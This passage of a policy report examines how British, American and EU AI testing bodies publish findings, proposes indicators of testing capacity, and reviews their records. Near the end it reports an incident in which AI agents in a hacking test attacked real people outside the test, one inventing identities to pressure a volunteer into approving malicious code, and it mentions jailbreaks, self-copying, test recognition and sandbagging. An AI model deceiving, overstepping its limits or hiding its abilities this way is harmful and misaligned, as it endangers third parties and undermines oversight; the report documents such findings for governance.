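| Publishing without approval | Who signs off the final text, and what happens if that person never replies? Can a minister order a pause in private? Who can dismiss the head of the body? |

Whether findings are published can depend entirely on what the agreement says happens if the developer doesn't reply. If the developer has 30 days to object and doesn't, the report can come out on day 31. If the agreement requires written approval, the developer can block the report by not replying.

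### The stop on American reports

The American centre never had a clear right to publish. NIST's official description gives it the job of leading unclassified evaluations but doesn't mention releasing the results, so publication depended on the goodwill of the officials above it.

In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Six days later Rozen, a Reuters reporter, found only an error message at the page's address. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the centre's staff were told to take the page down but were not told why. The removal took away the department's own notice of which companies had agreed to testing, but no test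 results.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directs the treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of another security agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, identifies the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The centre was expected to keep testing for the government's own use, and in July two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it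 was.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Budd (2026) argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that the centre's published work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He supported the NSA's role and asked only that the centre be allowed to publish "to the extent possible".

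Three assessments of individual models have appeared since then:

| Model and developer | Model released | Assessment published |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 17 July |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 23 July, updated 12 August |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | 17 September |

The centre finished the first assessment on 8 July, according to CAISI (2026), and released it nine days later. It produced the second, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), jointly with the British institute. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, gives the date of the third. The centre has also issued two guidance documents. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, therefore goes too far in reporting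 that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

All three models are Chinese, however. NIST's website lists no assessment of an American model since the June instruction, although American models do appear as comparisons. The GLM-5.2 assessment reports that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The text on Kimi K3 gives the leading American models' average result on a simulated network attack, 28.5 out of 32 steps.

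The instruction to stop may have had less effect than reported. Most of the roughly 40 evaluations were already private, and DeepSeek's are the only models named in NIST's list of evaluations between the centre's renaming in June 2025 and the instruction a year later. The list also includes a joint pre-release test with the British, but that dates from when the centre was the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

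It is unclear why the Chinese assessments continued. Officials may have exempted foreign models from the start, or they may have relented after Budd's letter, which arrived three weeks before the GLM-5.2 assessment came out. Either way, the public gets a lopsided picture. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Readers can compare their account of GLM-5.3 with a government assessment of its cyber capabilities. NIST's list has no comparable assessment of Claude, so readers depend on Anthropic, which sells Claude, for that half of the comparison.

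### Reporting to the White House

The centre has had little stable leadership to argue its case. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns used to work. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only weeks earlier, took over as acting head. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. The post was still vacant in November, and an acting head who also runs NIST is badly placed to insist on publishing an unwelcome result.

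In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

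These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and they may describe the same change. If the accounts are right, some of the centre's leaders now answer to a man who reportedly helped stop its reports.

Some people think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. There is some reason to expect more influence. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the model offline, but the decision came out of a contest among the president's advisers in which the test results seem to have counted for little. Scientists who work alongside those advisers might have more influence. The case for expecting more money is weaker, because Congress sets the centre's $10 million appropriation. In the summer a House committee's ceiling kept lawmakers from authorising more than $20 million. White House backing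 could help the centre get more, but Congress would still have to vote for it.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Outsiders would find this difficult to check, since a softened finding looks like any other. But a testing body can influence government without keeping its findings secret. It can brief the president a few days before publishing a report, as long as nobody at the briefing can cancel publication.

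Transformer argues that writing the centre's role into statute, as the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would, could help protect it from politics. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would protect the centre's reports only if the statute also included a right or duty to publish them.

The administration has also kept its testing rules private. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. That month, after a freedom of information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. Cairncross's office has since declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.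 Without the framework, outsiders can't check whether participating developers get a say over what the government publishes.

### What EU law allows the Commission to disclose

In the EU, the Commission decides whether to publish test results, and the developer has no veto. Neither Article 92 of the AI Act nor the Implementing Regulation has a provision on publication, so the Commission may publish results within the Act's confidentiality rules but has no duty to.

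The main rule, Article 78, requires the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It protects interests including trade secrets and source code, the conduct of investigations, and public and national security. Outside experts who run tests for the Commission must commit to the same standard and comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which imposes professional secrecy on EU officials even after they leave office. An expert who finds a serious danger and disagrees with the Commission's decision not to disclose it could not simply publish the confidential evidence.

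Suppose the Commission's testers find that a model supplies the missing step in a recipe for a nerve agent. The Commission shouldn't publish the step, and it couldn't publish the source code it inspected during testing. It could probably announce that the model had failed a test of chemical risk and that it had ordered the developer to fix the problem. It is less clear whether the Commission could publish the failure rate. Although the Commission would have produced that number itself, the developer could argue that it reveals something commercially valuable about the product. The procedural rules date only from July 2026, so there is little experience to settle the question.

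Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation sets out the European Commission's procedure for such disputes. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and describe each redaction in terms that can be made public. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may disclose even genuinely confidential information if there is an "overriding interest in its disclosure". The Commission must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision, which can't take effect for at least another week. A developer that objects on the last day can therefore delay disclosure by about two weeks, and longer if it persuades a court to suspend the decision.

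Article 9 sets a timetable only for information obtained for proceedings that could end in a fine. It doesn't cover an ordinary evaluation, where the developer has cooperated and nobody suspects a breach. The Commission would then have to work from Article 78 alone, and a cautious legal department might well advise it to say nothing.

Announcing that a developer refused access should be easier than publishing findings, because a missed deadline is unlikely to count as a trade secret. The Commission might still withhold the news to protect an investigation. The AI Office is also subject to political control, and its testers can't overrule commissioners who prefer to wait.

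### What AISI and the private evaluators can publish

UK AISI publishes more about named models than the American centre does. It has released named results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it could test without anyone's permission. It also names closed models, including two from OpenAI whose Zero Energy results came out on 1 December, 18 days after AISI's access to the newer one ended.

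These publications don't show what AISI's agreements would let it release over a developer's objection, because a report looks the same whether the developer approved it or had no say. Anyone assessing AISI should ask for the publication clause in each agreement and for an example of a report that a developer tried to stop. They should also ask about ministers, because AISI is part of a government department and no statute guarantees its independence. A British minister could presumably give it the same instruction that the American centre received.

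Some of AISI's findings reach the public through the developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document describing GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by the American centre. The developers write these documents, so they can choose which findings to include and how alarming to make them sound.

The private agreements announced this autumn are more explicit. Under Anthropic's October terms, Anthropic can't veto reports by METR, whose team works inside the company, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

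Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's November assessment, although METR's terms as written look better than OpenAI's, which add the possibility of delay. The redactions needn't breach the agreement. If "narrow" describes the permitted reasons for a redaction, a narrow reason can still cover most of a report when most of the evidence is about the company's internal work. METR kept its right to state its main conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust.

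OpenAI can request a delay but not impose one, so an assessor can refuse. An assessor may be reluctant to do so if it needs OpenAI's cooperation for future work. Transluce, for example, hopes to carry out a deeper assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, and OpenAI controls the access it would need. A public testing body that signs a similar agreement should include a maximum delay in days, so that its staff don't have to choose between publishing on time and staying on good terms with the developer.

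### When secrecy is justified

The danger of helping criminals is the best reason to withhold part of a finding. A report that explains exactly how testers got a chatbot to discuss anthrax would show others how to do the same. Test questions also need to stay private. Neither concern justifies hiding the result itself. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, discloses that the model achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 software flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. It also warns that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. These findings don't show an attacker how to exploit any of the flaws.

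Trade secrets also deserve protection, since a developer's training methods have commercial value and competitors would want to read about them. But developers can also claim trade secrecy to withhold embarrassing findings that buyers need to know about, such as that a model helps people write malicious software.

Developers may share less with testers if everything they say could end up in a report. Commerce Department officials similarly warned in the spring that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, as others in the administration wanted. If they are right, companies' trust depends on who holds the findings as well as on how many people read them, so classifying the tests wouldn't necessarily make developers more open. The concern about publishing applies most to bodies like AISI that rely on voluntary access, because a regulator that can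 order access has less to lose.

Publication lets a hospital or bank compare a developer's claims with an independent test before buying. It also lets other scientists find mistakes. Because AISI disclosed the router error in its December test, readers could allow for it. A secret report with the same error might have reached a minister without any outside check. If a testing body never publishes, outsiders may not notice that it is idle, mistaken or under political pressure. One way to monitor this is to track the proportion of tests that lead to a public report.

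Most disputes over publication are about details, so a testing body can usually publish something. The simplest compromise is a summary that gives the score, its uncertainty, the model version tested and the test conditions, but leaves out the prompts and the dangerous answers. The summary should also list any access the testers asked for and didn't get.

Delaying publication is reasonable when a developer needs time to fix a flaw, as long as the delay has an end date. The pause on American reports was tied to the implementation of an executive order, which could take months or years. The deadline for a single flaw can be much shorter. For instance, testers could give the developer 30 days and then publish the finding, leaving out the method if the flaw hasn't been fixed.

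Redactions do less harm when readers can see where they were made. The European Commission's questions for its January workshop include whether reports should indicate what the developer removed and whether the missing material affects the conclusions. The Commission also asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators should be free to publish the terms of their engagement and any refusals of access. The procedure in Article 9 suggests one answer, which is to publish a short description of every redaction. A reader would be reassured to learn that the developer had removed four pages on training methods that don't affect the conclusion, but would have reason for caution if it had removed the data behind the main estimate. Where the redactions cover most of the evidence, as in METR's November report, a second testing body could read the full version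 and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

Someone still has to apply each of these compromises, and that person may have reasons not to publish. A law or agreement can reduce this risk by making publication the default. The report would come out on a fixed date unless a named official ordered a delay in writing. The order, including its reasons and expiry date, would be public from the day it was signed.

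## Choosing indicators of testing capacity

A testing body's reports on models give outsiders little of the information they need to judge the body itself. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. That figure doesn't show how many models there were to test or how often AISI needed a developer's permission. Indicators of capacity can measure authority, inputs, activity or effect, and someone judging a testing body needs at least one of each.

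Authority is what the law or a contract allows, such as whether the body can order access and whether anyone can block a report. Anyone can check this by reading the text, and the answer holds until the text changes. Authority doesn't show whether the body has the staff to use it. The European AI Office, for example, would have the same power to order tests if its safety unit had no staff.

Inputs are the staff, money, computers and test suites that a body could use. They are useful for planning because they usually appear in a budget. But a body can have a hundred engineers and no model to test, and an increase in its budget may all go to research grants.

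Activity is what the body did in a given period, such as the tests it ran and the reports it released. It is the best evidence that the body can use its staff and money to test models. It is weaker evidence of what the body will be able to do next year, particularly where access to models is voluntary. Nothing in AISI's record of tests up to August 2026 suggested that it would lose access to new models in September.

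Indicators of effect measure changes that the tests caused, such as a developer fixing a weakness or postponing a release. Taxpayers fund testing to get these changes, but they are hard to attribute to the testers, since the developer may have found the same flaw itself. A good testing body might also have little visible effect in a year when the models were safe.

### Formulas and the data they need

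Authority mostly calls for yes-or-no answers. These indicators measure the rest:

| Indicator | Formula | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rate | Relevant releases tested ÷ all relevant releases | Dated list of releases, log of tests | Public announcements, testing body |
| Consent-free share | Tests that needed no developer consent ÷ all tests | Legal basis and access route for each test | Testing body, developers |
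| Access lead | Release date − first day testers could run the model | Access log, release date | Testing body, developers |
| Depth of access | Tests with the minimum access for their purpose ÷ all tests | Access requested and access granted | Testing body, developers |
| Publication rate | Tests with a public report ÷ all completed tests | Log of tests, published reports | Testing body, public website |
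| Publication delay | Publication date − date the test ended | Both dates | Testing body |
| Fix rate | Reported flaws confirmed as fixed ÷ all reported flaws | Flaw reports, results of retests | Testing body, developers |
| Technical vacancy rate | Empty funded technical posts ÷ all funded technical posts | Budgeted posts, staff in post | Personnel office, finance ministry |

The coverage rate depends on which releases count as relevant. The testing body should define these in writing before the year starts. It could, for example, include every model in the EU's systemic-risk category and count a family of near-identical versions once. Anyone can compile most of the list from public announcements, but it will be missing models that developers use only internally, and only the developers know how many of those there are.

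A test needed no consent if the developer could not have prevented it by refusing. This includes tests on downloaded weights and tests under a law that compels access, even if the developer was happy to cooperate. Tests through a customer account belong in a separate count because the developer can close the account.

The access lead is positive if testers could run the model before its release and negative if they could run it only afterwards. Each agency needs its own figure because access can differ between agencies. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, federal agencies had uneven access to Claude Mythos, and the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access weeks after the model's limited release.

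The EU's access rules, published in its legal database EUR-Lex, already put the deadline and technical means of access on record. Officials would only have to add when access was provided and what was missing.

Depth is the hardest of these to turn into a number. Counting the tests that got the minimum access for their purpose is safer than averaging scores for the levels that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe, from 0 for no access before release to 3 for white-box access. An average treats the steps between levels as equal, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as the step from 2 to 3. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also puts logs, training details and versions without safeguards in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

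A developer's statement that it has repaired a flaw isn't enough to establish the fix rate. The testers have to try the attack again, so they need access after the original test ends.

### What "12 models tested" leaves out

Suppose a hypothetical testing body counts 20 relevant releases in a year, 16 closed and four open-weight. It tests nine of the closed models by agreement with their developers and three of the open-weight models without seeking permission. It publishes six reports, and the minister announces that 12 models were tested.

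A body that tests 12 of 20 model releases in a year has a coverage rate of 60%. If it tested ten of 12 the year before, it has tested more releases this year, but its coverage has fallen from 83%.

The body can test three of the 12 models it tests now without the developer's consent, so its consent-free share is 25%. If every developer withdrew cooperation, the body could still test those three, but its coverage would drop to 15% and it couldn't test any closed model.

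The body got access to seven closed models before release, with leads of 20, 14, 12, 11, 5, 4 and 2 days. It got access to the other two closed models 6 and 15 days after release, and to the three open-weight models on release day. The median lead across all twelve models was three days. A full test takes ten days, so the body finished only four tests before release.

The tests were meant to measure what each model could do if its safeguards failed. Testers removed the safeguards from the three open-weight models, and developers supplied versions of five closed models without safeguards. The depth indicator is therefore 8 of 12 tests, or 67%. In the other four tests, refusals may have hidden what the model could do.

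Six of the 12 tests have published reports, a publication rate of 50%. The six reports appeared 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 days after testing ended, a median delay of 35 days. That median excludes withheld reports. If the six tests without published reports all ended more than 90 days ago, the median delay for all 12 is over 90 days.

The body reported 40 flaws to developers, who say they have fixed 30. Retests confirmed 18 of those fixes, and the body no longer has the access to check the other 12. The fix rate is therefore at least 45%, and would be 75% if the other 12 fixes also worked.

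Ten of the body's 40 funded technical posts are vacant, a rate of 25%. The ten include all four biology posts, so the vacancy rate in biology is 100% and the body has nobody to mark its own biology tests.

| What happened to the 20 releases | Number |
|---|---|
| The body tested the model | 12 |
| The test had the minimum access for its purpose | 8 |
| The public can read a report | 6 |
| The test finished before release | 4 |
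| The test needed no consent | 3 |
| The test finished before release, had the minimum access and led to a public report | 1 |
| The test finished before release and needed no consent | 0 |

The minister's figure is accurate, but all four tests that finished before release needed the developer's permission. The number that finished before release without permission, which is zero, is more important to a government that wants to know whether it can depend on its own testers.

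None of these figures measures the quality of the tests. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) propose four standards for evaluations: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. Internal validity is whether a result is right under the test conditions, and external validity is whether it holds outside them. Someone with technical training has to read a sample of the tests to judge these two.

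### Combining the indicators into one score

Legislators often want a single number for testing capacity. The OECD, which publishes many composite scores, finds them easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, but warns that users often misread them because they can't see how the scores were produced. The choice of formula can easily change which of two testing bodies ranks higher.

*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, a 2026 review of such methods, sets out a family of averages that covers the main choices. With n equally weighted scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

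M = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) uses p to set how far strengths can offset weaknesses. If p is 1, the result is the ordinary average, and a high score on one part fully offsets a low score on another. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

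Here are three invented bodies with scores for legal right, staff, money and power to publish, in that order:

| Body | Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal right, strong otherwise | 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong, but short of staff | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.6 |
| Middling throughout | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

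The average ranks the body with no legal right above the middling one, although a developer could stop it from testing a closed model before release by refusing access. The lowest score avoids that mistake but rates the understaffed body no higher than the middling one, which is weaker on everything except staffing. A pass mark of 0.7 on every part is even cruder because all three bodies fail, so the one that needs a few more engineers gets the same result as the one that needs new legislation.

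*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) applied a strict rule of this kind in a simulation of how organisations govern AI agents. An organisation had to meet the threshold on every indicator to reach the second level of a maturity scale. Organisations using the paper's proposed approach reached that level in about 20% of runs. Those using two simpler approaches never did, because each approach failed on particular indicators, such as how quickly staff could revoke an agent's credentials. Under such a rule, a low level shows that something essential is missing, but not what it is or how much work would fix it.

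The geometric mean gives the most sensible order in the table, but it blocks a high score only when one part is exactly zero. If a generous assessor gave the body with no legal right 0.1 for a friendly letter from a developer, its score would rise from 0 to 0.52. One remedy is to set any score below a stated minimum to zero before multiplying. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which presents a method for comparing how efficiently organisations use AI models, also suggests comparing the geometric mean with the ordinary average, because a wide gap shows that a good average depends on offsetting a real weakness. The gap is 0.68 for the body with no legal right and about 0.01 for the understaffed one.

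Averaging indicators is defensible when the resources they measure can replace each other. For example, a borrowed virologist can do some of the work of one on staff, and free access from a developer saves money on tokens. An average is also reasonable for tracking one body from year to year while its legal powers stay the same.

Taking the lowest score, or requiring a pass mark on each part, is better for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the state could test a closed model next month if the developer refused. The review compares essential parts to the nutrients a crop needs, since the scarcest one limits the crop's growth. But this rule is a poor guide to how much a government is learning now. AISI has no power to order access, so it would score zero, the same as a ministry with no testers.

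It is probably best to answer the yes-or-no questions separately, show the other indicators side by side and publish no total. If a funding formula needs a number, the geometric mean with stated minimums does the least harm. Someone other than the testing body should choose the weights. One established method gives each country or organisation the weights that make its own score highest. Unless those weights are limited, a testing body can ignore the part it does worst.

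### How the numbers get gamed or misread

The easiest way to raise a count of tests is to test easy models. Suppose a body has tested 12 of the 20 models on its list. It could download five small open-weight models, test them and announce 17 tests without learning anything more about the frontier. Its coverage rate would still be 60% if it kept to its original list, but would appear to reach 85% if it added the five tests to the numerator and left the denominator at 20. A body can also report 100% coverage every year by counting only the models it had access to in the denominator.

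A government could also inflate its count of tests by including reports from assessors that developers hired. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose, and proposes a federal clearinghouse to assign auditors instead. A government should count a contractor's test only if a public body chose the contractor, the model and the questions.

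If a testing body finds few flaws, the model may be robust or the tests may be weak. Shallow access to the model makes weak tests more likely. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, notes that in one evaluation, nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance by the model without access to its internal reasoning. Results are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports they can do with up to 80% accuracy.

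One way to estimate how many flaws testers miss is to give the same model to two teams that don't share notes. Suppose team A finds ten flaws, team B finds eight, and four are on both lists. Team B found 40% of team A's flaws. If its eight flaws are also 40% of all the flaws in the model, the total is about 20, of which the two teams have found 14. The true total is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find tends to be hard for the other.

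A large count of flaws can also mislead. Beaumont reports 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise on AI agents with the security company Grey Swan, and "dozens" from biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic. The exercises counted different things, and a single method that defeats all of a chatbot's biological safeguards could matter more than thousands of minor failures. Because flaws differ in severity, a testing body can also raise its fix rate by reporting trivial ones that developers can repair quickly. Publishing a separate fix rate for serious flaws would make that harder.

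A manager can lower the vacancy rate without hiring anyone. If the hypothetical body abolished its ten empty posts, its vacancy rate would fall from 25% to zero, but the body would still have nobody who understood biology. Reports should therefore give the number of people in post alongside the rate. A body can also make its publication figures look better by splitting one report into three or releasing the flattering results first.

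An unused power is harder to interpret. Suppose that, of the eight releases the invented body didn't test, developers refused access to five and the body never asked for access to the other three. Parliament then gives it the power to order access, and a year later it has issued no orders. If refusals have fallen from five to none and developers now provide models earlier, the threat of an order is probably working. If developers again refused access to five models and the body did nothing, the power isn't working, perhaps because the body has no lawyers to draft an order or because a minister objects. Since the number of orders is zero in both cases, the body should also publish its requests for access, the refusals, and what it did about each refusal.

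### Scorecards that already exist

None of the published scorecards described here measures all four parts of testing capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) covers the most countries. It grades 24 countries on 22 indicators, from S for the best arrangements down to D, and deliberately gives no totals or rankings. Fewer than 40% of the countries reached S or A for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and related tests.

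A country can get an A on that indicator without having a public testing body. It needs only published results from domestic institutions, covering both attacks on specific models and tests of whole systems or agents. The scorecard accepts companies' own safety documents as sources, so a country with a large developer may do well because the developer tests itself. The scorecard also records whether a budget for AI governance exists, but not its size. Another item covers laws that require an assessment before some AI systems go into use. Outside assessors can do that work, so a yes on this item doesn't mean officials can pick a model and order access to it.

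In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) use 25 criteria that cover a regulator's authority, staff and funding, and whether reviewers have enough independence and access. None is specifically about testers' freedom to publish. They score official documents from 1 to 5, and state that a high score isn't evidence of enforcement.

Prabhakar and colleagues' default total is a weighted average in which institutional capacity counts for one-thirtieth. A country that scored 1 on institutional capacity and 4 on everything else would get a total of 3.9. They warn that a total can conceal this kind of weakness, and advise readers to look at the separate results first. They also mark an item "not scorable" when the evidence is missing, instead of giving it the lowest score. Anyone compiling the indicators above should do the same, because a body that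 doesn't disclose its vacancy rate may have many vacancies or none.

Other tools help regulators assess themselves. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* offers three levels of detail, from a summary to individual regulatory activities. The Australian Department of Finance's *Regulator Maturity Model and Self-Assessment tool* is for all national government regulators and isn't specific to AI. Both are good ways for managers to find gaps, but a regulator that rates its own capacity has the same conflict of interest as a developer that tests its own model.

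Medicine has a stronger model because the World Health Organization (WHO) assesses national regulators from outside. Its benchmarking tool has about 300 indicators and four maturity levels, and level 3 is the minimum for overseeing medicines locally, according to the Gates Foundation, which supported the tool's development. *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)*, from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists laboratory testing as a separate function, alongside inspections and market surveillance. Slides from WHO (2019) show that the tool marks each detailed item as critical or non-critical and ties it to a maturity level. An AI version could treat the right to order a test as critical and a slightly late report as non-critical, which would avoid the worst faults of both the average and the pass mark.

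The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains two reporting requirements relevant to capacity. Article 112 requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and whether it needs more resources. Article 70 requires member states to report every two years on the money and staff of their national authorities, which mostly supervise AI products rather than general-purpose models. Neither article requires the reports to include a coverage rate or a count of tests.

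A legislature could get all of these indicators except the vacancy rate by requiring one public table a year, with a row for every relevant release. Each row would give the dates of the request for access, the first working access, the model's release, the end of the test and the report. It would also state the legal basis for the test, any access the developer refused, and how many flaws the testers reported and later confirmed as fixed. A release that the body never asked to test would still get a row, with most of its cells empty.

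## The testing records of the British, American and European bodies

The two bodies with long testing records, AISI and the American centre, can't order a developer to cooperate. The European AI Office can, but there is no public sign that it has ordered a test.

### AISI's first two years

AISI started evaluating models in November 2023 and was testing them before release by February 2024. That April, it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly, according to AISI's list of updates. The fullest account of this early work is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which pools results from two years of testing. AISI didn't intend the report to compare models or developers, so it is of little use for choosing between them.

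In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the hacking tasks suited to a person with less than a year's experience, and by late 2025 they completed half. On software tasks that take a person more than an hour, their success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to 42% in mid-2025.

Models overtook biologists with doctorates on a set of open-ended questions in early 2024. The biologists averaged 38%, and the best models later scored about 61%, which is 60% higher. Between 2023 and 2025, the success rate on tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60%. AISI had seen no evidence by then of models trying this unprompted.

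AISI also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Of two models released six months apart, one had safeguards that took 40 times as much expert effort to get past as the other's.

In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling roughly every eight months or faster. By May 2026 it reported that the length was doubling every few months, and the pace was still increasing. A government that had based its plans on the December figure would have had to revise them within half a year.

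### Named models and their flaws

In 2026 AISI published results for individual closed models that it had tested by agreement with their developers. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 had completed it too. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

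Ten attempts are too few to show which was better. At the 95% confidence level, three successes are consistent with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, and two with 3% to 56%. On AISI's hardest separate hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that The Decoder puts within the margin of error. The tests still show that two companies had reached roughly the same level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that no model had at the time completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

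AISI's experts also spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past its safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI produced a patch, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether it worked.

The same doubt applies to the several vulnerabilities credited to AISI in the 2026 system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the documents in which developers describe each model's abilities and risks. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes reproducing, mitigating and retesting jailbreaks as people report them. This is evidence that outside findings lead to repairs, but OpenAI does the retesting itself.

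Repairs matter a good deal for a model like Fable 5. Anthropic built filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anyone who gets past the filters presumably reaches Fable 5, so one flaw could undo most of the protection.

### The test that reached real people

The best-documented change resulting from AISI's testing is to its own procedures. In July 2026 it ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' cyber filters off and internet access enabled. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people and organisations outside the test.

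In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one volunteer to approve the code. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

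Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%). These rates come from one badly designed exercise and are weak evidence about ordinary use. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI also points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents what internet use was allowed.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. The test itself had no dedicated monitoring. AISI has since begun introducing it and now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It also planned an outside review by METR. In September, AISI published a new evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra made similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

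A regulator that can test powerful agents can also cause an accident with them. AISI had left internet access on because that was common practice with weaker models, and it admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. A newer testing body might well make the same mistake if it copied another body's set-up without asking when anyone last checked it.

### The December result and its conditions

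By November AISI was testing on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of 74% or more, so 12 attempts were enough to support a strong conclusion about this network.

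How far the conclusion extends to real networks depends on the test conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards | The public versions would refuse more often |
| Automatic defences, but no security team responding | Made the attack easier |
| A set-up error gave extra access to internal systems, though no login details | Made the attack easier, as if the intruder already had a foothold |
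| No deliberately planted way in | Made the attack harder than in AISI's earlier networks |
| No internet access | Probably made the attack harder |
| A small network with no cloud systems or real users | Could go either way, with fewer ways in but less to search |

The result shows that both Astra models can move through a reasonably well-defended network on their own once they have a foothold, but not that they could get that foothold from outside or stay hidden from people looking for them. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

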